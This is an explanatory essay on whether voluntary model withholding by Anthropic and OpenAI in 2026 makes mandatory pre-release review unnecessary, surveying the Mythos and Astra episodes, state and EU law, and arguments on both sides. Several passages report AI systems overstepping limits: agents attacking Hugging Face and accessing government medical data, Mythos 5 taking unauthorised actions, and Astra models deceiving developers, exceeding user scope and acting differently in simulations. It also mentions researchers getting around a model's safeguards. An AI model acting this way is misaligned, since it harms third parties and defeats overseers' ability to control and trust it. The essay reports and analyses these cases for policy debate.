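# Does voluntary restraint by a few AI labs show that mandatory review is unnecessary?

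## Which models labs have held back, and what the law requires

AI companies sometimes withhold a model because they consider it dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading US developers, did so repeatedly in 2026, and no US law required them to submit their models for approval. Some commentators took these decisions as proof that governments need not review AI models before release, since the companies had shown that they would hold a dangerous model back unprompted. Others concluded that review was needed, because models had become dangerous enough to worry their own makers and nobody outside the companies had a binding say in what was done with them.

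The question was fairly abstract until the spring of 2026. By then the best models could find and exploit flaws in widely used software better than all but the most skilled specialists, so releasing one without safeguards might do serious damage. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Trump administration became significantly more concerned about frontier AI after Anthropic restricted one such model in April. More decisions to delay or restrict models followed over the summer and autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the latest on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also outlines a federal law on frontier AI.

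A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Voluntary withholding* is a developer's decision, not required by law, to cancel, delay or restrict the release of a model it considers dangerous. *Mandatory review* is a legal duty to submit a model to a government body or an approved outside reviewer, which assesses it before release and can delay or block it. A law that only requires companies to publish their test results is therefore not mandatory review, and neither is testing by an agency when companies choose to submit their models.

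How much a company can withhold depends on how it releases its models. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters produced by training, can run the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download the weights and cannot take the release back afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet, so they can choose their customers, filter requests and switch a model off. Each has also published a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework). The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them.

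### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI labs were holding back models before the present dispute. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish the full version. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, cited fear of malicious use, such as fake news, impersonation and spam produced at scale. OpenAI had no cases of misuse to cite and inferred the risk from the model's ability to write fluent paragraphs. It published the weights of a small version immediately, those of two larger versions in May and August, and those of the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some research partners had access before then. Others in effect had access too, because two young computer scientists from Brown University trained and published their own copy of the full model in August.

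OpenAI released the GPT-2 weights in stages, none of which it could reverse. Anthropic had finer control when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, because it kept the weights and chose who could use the model.

Anthropic had found a jump in hacking ability in Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at security came from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used the model over the preceding weeks to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had survived for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of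 code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws into an attack that turned an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The model did nearly all of this work without human steering.

These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, but outsiders could check some of them. The maintainers of the affected software had patched the three flaws above by the time of the announcement. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the details that lets anyone confirm later that the company knew of those flaws in April.

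Anthropic made the decision itself, while discussing the model's abilities with US officials. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its direct competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All were to use the model defensively, to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The restricted model was therefore also a commercial product, with a short list of customers. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

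In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. On 2 June, it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, nine weeks after the April announcement, it released a Mythos-class model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had moved from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version.

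The design of Fable 5 partly reconciles the two June statements, which seem to conflict. On 2 June Anthropic had said that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, because much defensive security work looks like an attack. Fable 5 gave up some of the precision. When a request touched certain topics, the system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the filter conservatively, accepting that it would catch harmless requests too. The company put the rate at under 5% of sessions, and said it had chosen this tuning to release the model quickly as well as safely. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Anthropic had met its April standard by a cruder method or had lowered the standard. *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic's later account, reports that Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards and that a federal export control directive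 interrupted access on 12 June.

Anthropic has since made it normal practice to split a model into a public and a restricted version. Its September models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), are again one model with two levels of safeguards. In October it opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions. Restricted access began as an emergency measure for about 50 organisations and is now a system of licences that the company itself issues.

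### August and September 2026

Two events led to OpenAI's decisions in August about models still in development. Earlier in the summer, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Then, in the first week of August, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed a large advance in hacking skill.

A model reaches "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Earlier OpenAI models had reached the level below, "High". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical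 level for Astra. This was a cautious point at which to act, because the company had not yet established that the model could do these things. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and committed to having government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

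OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. A significant number of Astra workloads were also still on hold, and OpenAI gave no end date for either. It reported that the new monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff could still use Astra in environments that met the new requirements, and safety research had priority for access to them.

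Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. It also notes that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. The August decision was voluntary in that OpenAI wrote the commitment and no regulator enforced the pause. But the company was also keeping a public promise, which outsiders can check more easily than a case-by-case decision.

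Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping altogether.

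The clearest case of withholding came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. The concern was the model's conduct, whereas in August it had been a dangerous skill. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

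OpenAI published little of the underlying evidence. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that the company had not publicly defined what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but said the available information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's standard, but not by how much or how demanding the standard was.

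Ray's headline described OpenAI as shelving the model, while the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but in mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling it, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers had expected a new Astra in October.

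### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November applies to *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text and other data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Several news reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), described the delay as a pause in the release of Anthropic's next model, but that model did not yet exist. Strictly speaking, the delay slows development and falls outside the definition of voluntary withholding, although a later start will presumably mean a later release.

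Amodei said the delay was proactive and did not follow a security incident or any credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its *alignment*, the degree to which a model follows its users' intentions and acts on acceptable values. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race whose US leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart". Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on the Nasdaq earlier in the month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

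The same essay describes two decisions that fit the definition better but drew less attention. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches, because its misuse classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. The pause has a condition for ending but no end date. Anthropic had also delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it kept testing the model and strengthened its monitoring. In the passages Johnson quoted, Amodei did not name the models or give the length of the delays, so these decisions are harder to assess than the restriction of Mythos.

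Alongside the delay, more than 100 Anthropic employees, several of them senior, were moving from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had moved in earlier months. Outside testers from organisations such as METR and SecureBio now work inside the company with access like an employee's. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Nolan compared this trial with the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants across the industry for significantly more powerful models.

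### What a company can still do with a withheld model

In nearly all of these episodes, the company delayed a release, slowed training or limited who could use the model. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months, and the public got a Mythos-class model after nine weeks. The only cancellation was GPT-6.1 Astra, and its successor followed within two months. This pattern is roughly consistent with what the companies say, since both present restraint as a way to gain time for safeguards, and Amodei has called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A critic could call it a series of short postponements. The record contains no case in which a leading developer found a level of capability too dangerous and then stayed below it permanently.

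A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on real software for weeks before telling the public that the model existed, and some partners also had it for several weeks. OpenAI went on training and testing Astra wherever its new security rules allowed. A company can hardly learn to make a model safe without running it, but internal use carries its own risks. The best evidence is the summer's incidents, which withholding the models from customers would not have prevented. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents under OpenAI's control. Anthropic's incidents involved models running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of a test, and in one case an outside firm's testing environment was misconfigured.

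Internal use also matters because a company can use a strong model to help design the next one, so a model that no customer sees may still speed up the whole field. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is an attempt to restrain this kind of internal use. A law that covered only release would not restrict it.

### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model for review before releasing it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading companies signed in September, is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

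Some states and the European Union have binding rules. The three most important laws differ in scope and in the powers they give regulators.

| Law | Date of effect | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty | Can a regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
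| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not by refusing approval in advance, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

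California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The act's thresholds for such risks are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use. The act also protects whistleblowers.

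Restraint in 2026 may not have been purely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If it does not, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. A company that has promised in its framework to hold back a certain kind of model may therefore break the law by releasing one. The developer still decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also small for these companies. Still, a promise such as the one behind OpenAI's August pause now has some legal weight in California, which it would not have had a year earlier.

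New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar in substance but has yet to take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The version lawmakers passed that June banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed the ban. CSIS recounts that an earlier requirement for third-party evaluation met fierce opposition in New York and was left out of the signed text, and that California's legislators added an outside-evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires third-party audits. In CSIS's view, the most demanding state proposals failed, most notably California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, while bills closer to what companies already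 did became law.

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator control over release. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must tell the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets that threshold or when they learn that it will. They must then evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. The act does not require them to use an outside evaluator. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they also send the EU's AI Office a safety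 report on each systemic-risk model around the time of release.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds this necessary, it can request that the provider restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a provider that fails to comply. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations. For newer models, the Commission's powers have applied in full since 2 August 2026, the same week OpenAI warned about Astra. The Commission can act against a model it believes is dangerous, but a provider that has met its own duties can launch a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

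## The case that restraint makes a mandate unnecessary

A month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the Trump administration was considering an executive order that might have required government approval for new AI models. Some officials wanted a process like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thought this would be a mistake. Anthropic had found the danger and acted on it unprompted, and Lyons wrote in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that "no government mandate was needed to address Mythos".

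Lyons uses Mythos as an illustration. His underlying argument is about incentives, which he expects to work on other companies too.

### Why Lyons expects companies to police themselves

The argument starts from the fact that a developer can test its model throughout training, so it will usually learn of a dangerous ability before any official does. President Trump made much the same point in September when he said that the models are very complex and very hard for somebody else to get into, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Lyons notes that developers cannot eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and he doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe when its own makers cannot predict such failures. He claims only that developers understand their models better than officials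 do, not that they understand them fully. That claim is more convincing for a model's abilities than for the strength of its safeguards, since Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards after Anthropic had judged the model ready for the public.

Knowing about a danger does not make a company act on it, so Lyons also argues that when the stakes are high, reputation and commercial interest give a company reason to police itself. He does not explain how, but banks and software companies buy these models, and they would presumably hesitate to buy from a developer whose last release had helped criminals break into their systems. A developer can also earn money from a restricted model, as Anthropic did by charging for access to Mythos. The incentive is weaker if customers cannot trace an attack to a particular model, or if the company expects to gain more by releasing first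 than it would lose from a scandal.

Lawsuits are meant to reinforce the motive for restraint. According to an analysis in Lawfare, tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them, already applies to frontier developers by default because it covers a vast range of risky activities without a separate statute for each. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), Lyons opposed Colorado's special rules for AI-assisted decisions and argued that courts should apply existing law on negligence, fraud and discrimination whether a person or a machine caused the harm. He approved of Utah's law, which prevents a company from excusing a breach of consumer protection law by blaming its AI.

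Both leading labs now have reason to take lawsuits seriously. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Lyons expects standards to grow out of this litigation. Each case yields information about which capabilities, uses and design choices cause real injury. Practitioners turn these lessons into standards, which they can revise with experience and which can influence later cases. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) consider tort law the area of law most likely to govern harm from AI. Their paper, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveys reported decisions to show how courts use standards in negligence and product liability cases. In principle, Anthropic's handling of Mythos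 could therefore put some pressure on its competitors. A rival that sold a comparable model without safeguards might have to explain to a jury why it had taken less care.

Some evidence suggests that this process has begun. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) describes judges and juries defining responsible use of AI case by case. Lyons concedes that this process is "slower and messier" than licensing, and its slowness may be its main weakness. Fathom's *Do AI developers have a duty to keep* argues that by the time a case reaches a courtroom, the field will have changed too much for companies to learn from the verdict what reasonable care now requires. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, calls litigation "anything but efficient" and blames it for delaying better products, so Lyons's likely allies do not all share his confidence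 in the courts. Lawsuits also come after the injury, which is tolerable for most faulty products but much less so for a catastrophe whose costs exceed what the developer could pay.

### Officials, companies and other commentators

Trump has drawn a similar conclusion from the companies' behaviour. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters on 29 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He and six technology executives had just signed the White House accord, which commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the accord's guiding principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology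 safely". The accord leaves room for a later mandate, acknowledging that writing these steps into law may make sense over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who signed the accord, called it a start.

Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, relies on a different kind of cooperation. He writes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that most major developers "already participated voluntarily in testing and safety initiatives". He would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money for its voluntary testing, and he fears that making testing mandatory would turn a collaborator into an adversary. His view predates Mythos. When seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, his center's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) praised such commitments as much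 faster to create and refine than laws. But a company that lets the government test its model has not agreed to withhold it if the results are bad. Castro writes that the more important question is what happens once the government has access.

In the Washington Examiner, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), by Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the government could manage the risks without a licensing system because it already had ways to work with developers, who had "already shown their willingness" to cooperate. By July he was asking Congress for a law. His *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models and turned a nominally voluntary process into "a licensing system in disguise", though the companies had not become less cooperative. He still rejected FDA-style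 approval, but he wanted a statute with clear criteria, limited to significant risks, that would also restrain the officials applying it. In October, his *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) nevertheless welcomed the White House accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard. A person can thus oppose mandatory review and still think that voluntary arrangements need a law to govern them.

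The companies whose restraint is the main evidence for this position do not hold it themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. This does not refute Lyons, who would expect established companies to welcome licensing because they can afford it more easily than new competitors can.

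### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives the position some formal support. It uses game theory to model two teams racing to dominate a market with AI. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The first team to finish wins a large prize, or the teams share it if they tie. If an unsafe team wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability *r*.

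When the race is short, the prize matters far more than any income along the way, so *s* and *r* largely determine the result. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability *r*. The pair does better by being safe when *s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

A team choosing on its own has less reason to be safe, because it loses the whole prize if its rival is unsafe. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it chooses safety, it gets half the prize when its rival is safe and nothing when its rival is unsafe. If it chooses to be unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival or half against an unsafe one, and gets it sooner, but risks disaster. Safety is better only when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), a higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, both teams would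 gain if both were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, as in the paper's main examples, this happens when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

A regulator could punish all unsafe behaviour, but in the model this also suppresses risk-taking below the lower threshold, where both teams gain from it. To punish only where necessary, the regulator would have to know the speed and the risk in advance. Han and colleagues let the teams promise to be safe before they start. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A rival that punishes also slows itself down. A team that never promised is not punished. Han and colleagues then calculate which strategies become common in a population of 100 players who tend to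 copy more successful players.

Voluntary promises produced the better outcome at every level of risk. When disaster was unlikely, teams that refused to promise and took risks were the most common. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the teams that did best made the promise, kept it and punished those who broke it. At higher risks, teams that were safe without any promise became the most common. Nobody had to measure the risk beforehand, an advantage that opponents of licensing also see in leaving the decision to companies.

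The result depends on sanctions, because some teams make the promise and break it if punishing a cheat harms the punisher about as much as it harms the cheat. Teams that refuse to promise also face pressure, because teams willing to commit will race unsafely against them. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos in April without waiting for a matching promise from its competitors. In the model, teams that act safely without such a promise do best only when disaster is quite likely.

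Existing arrangements in the US have little of this enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies face no legally enforceable punishment for departing from the voluntary risk assessments in the June executive order, which leaves only reputation and public scrutiny to deter them. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's reputation could serve as punishment, so the condition might be met without a law if customers reacted strongly enough. California's SB 53 comes closer to the model because it makes developers' published promises enforceable, but its fines are too small to slow a frontier lab.

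Two of the model's simplifications also limit what it can show about AI policy. First, a disaster in the model harms only the team that took the risk, whereas a cyberattack would mostly harm people outside the race. Counting their losses would make safety worthwhile at lower levels of risk. Second, the paper compares promises with punishment for unsafe development and does not model approval before release. The paper's discussion of vaccines covers this difference, since vaccine makers can collect the prize only after satisfying the authorities that the product is safe. Mandatory review would change the AI race in the same way, but the paper leaves that case to future work. Its findings favour enforceable promises over blanket punishment. They do not show that unenforced restraint is enough.

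### How much the inference claims

"No mandate was needed" can mean that government review would have added nothing in the case of Mythos. This assumes that a reviewer would have imposed the same restriction, no earlier and with no further conditions. The timing gives the claim some support. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* notes that Anthropic announced the restriction nearly 60 days before Trump signed the order for even a voluntary testing programme. But the fact that Anthropic acted without a mandate does not show that a mandate would have changed nothing, because a reviewer might have limited the company's own use of the model or set terms for the partners.

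The public release of Fable 5 in June is a harder case for this claim, because the government intervened. Londoño objects that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation, and that, according to Anthropic, officials had earlier assured the company the model was safe. His criticism may be fair, but it concerns the quality of the intervention, and the company and the government still reached different decisions about the same model.

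A stronger claim is that Anthropic and OpenAI need no mandate for their future models either. This requires the motives behind their restraint in 2026 to persist when a delay costs more or the danger is less obvious. Lyons's account of incentives is meant to show that they will. OpenAI's record is mixed. The company paused training in August, but Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had called for faster testing, and the testing lacked appropriate security checks.

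The claim that no developer needs a mandate is broader still. It holds only if every company capable of building a frontier model knows its model well, has a reputation worth protecting and fears the courts. Two companies' conduct cannot establish this, so the claim rests almost entirely on Lyons's mechanism, which looks weakest for a developer that has few cautious customers or is beyond the reach of American courts. Yet a law would cover all frontier developers, including those that have never withheld anything, so rejecting it as unnecessary requires this broadest claim. Someone who accepts only that Anthropic and OpenAI can be trusted needs a further argument against a mandate, for example that it would do more harm than good.

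### Objections to a mandate that do not rest on restraint

Most opponents of mandatory review have arguments that do not depend on any lab having held back a model. Lyons gives these more space than he gives Mythos. Drawing on his colleague Bronwyn Howell, he distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. He argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, but that a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs, so a certificate of safety would offer false reassurance. He adds that compliance costs would protect incumbents. Castro compares AI models to speech and publishing, where US law generally punishes harm afterwards rather than requiring permission in advance. He also warns of delay, political interference and foreign competition, and would rather fix the insecure software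 that attackers already exploit.

Other writers make their case without citing the companies' restraint. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance bases his case entirely on the FDA's record with medicines. A Cato Institute commentary on Mythos argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to foresee the consequences of heavy regulation, and cites OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2 as a sign that what seems dangerous today may become ordinary. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who favours "permissionless innovation", would have the government enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*.

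The economic commentator James Pethokoukis also seems to have made up his mind before Anthropic acted. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), he considers it unimportant for policy whether the company overstated Mythos's hacking abilities. He wrote that Mythos had changed the political debate but "didn't change the right answer".

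## The case that restraint cannot replace a mandate

Supporters of mandatory review can accept that the labs decided well in 2026. The day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Jasper Jackson gave the company "a fair bit of credit" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), but he found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was making the decision at all.

### Who should decide

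Jackson objects mainly to the company's power to decide, even if it decides well. He calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to judge whether each more capable model is safe enough for the public, and he wants governments to assess models and decide. People outside the company bear much of the risk of a release, but they have no say in it and usually cannot see the evidence.

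The public also depends on OpenAI's judgment of the models it does release. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Jackson writes that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had released one model with worrying tendencies and withheld the next, and no outsider had a binding say in either decision.

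In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that Dario Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf expects commercial ambition to warp good intentions, so he would not leave the pace of AI development to anyone in Amodei's position. In *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, Rogelberg (2025) reports that Amodei himself told 60 Minutes that a few AI leaders, including him, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

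This argument does not depend on how the companies behave, so a longer record of good decisions would not answer it. Lyons asks whether a mandate would improve on what companies already do, while Jackson asks who is entitled to decide. They could therefore agree on every fact about GPT-6.1 Astra and still disagree about the law.

One reader of Jackson's article replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. Mandatory review would still let a developer withhold any model. The developer would lose only the power to release one over the reviewer's objection. A harder problem is that the argument for a mandate assumes officials have a better claim to decide than executives do. That is easier to accept of governments in general than of an administration that was openly at odds with Anthropic, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* noted in April.

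### Whether the next company would do the same

Just Security, a law and policy journal, considered Anthropic's handling of Mythos reasonable but added that "the next company's choices might not" be. No regulator could have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos or prevented a general release. The next model with similar abilities might come from a lab whose leaders favour rapid deployment, or from one that publishes its models' weights.

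The same company might also choose differently next time. Jackson points to OpenAI's repeated failures to secure its models internally. He also cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. He thinks Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which trail the leaders, have an even stronger incentive to release quickly.

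Voluntary restraint could fail even if each developer is fairly dependable. Suppose five companies each build a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of holding it back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance that at least one dangerous model is released. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a government reviewer would make mistakes too. But when a single release could do great damage, restraint by two labs leaves most of the problem unsolved.

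Passing a law does not by itself close this gap. Just Security criticizes the EU AI Act for requiring companies to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much or how the reduction will be measured. Companies therefore still largely decide what level of risk is acceptable. Advocates who make this argument conclude that a mandate needs a standard as well as a reviewer.

### Restraint as evidence for a mandate

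Some advocates draw the opposite conclusion to Lyons from the same events. In their view, a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous is acknowledging, against its immediate commercial interest, that dangerous models exist. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued along these lines in a letter to President Trump on 11 May. It wrote that, because of Mythos, voluntary oversight led by developers should give way to structured checks before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To ARI, these agreements suggested that the industry itself now thought its models too consequential "to rely on developer discretion alone".

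Restraint also gives some evidence that labs can hold a model back without the crippling harm that opponents of review say delays would do to American developers. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for nine weeks and remained a leading lab. OpenAI cancelled a flagship model and released a better-behaved successor within two months.

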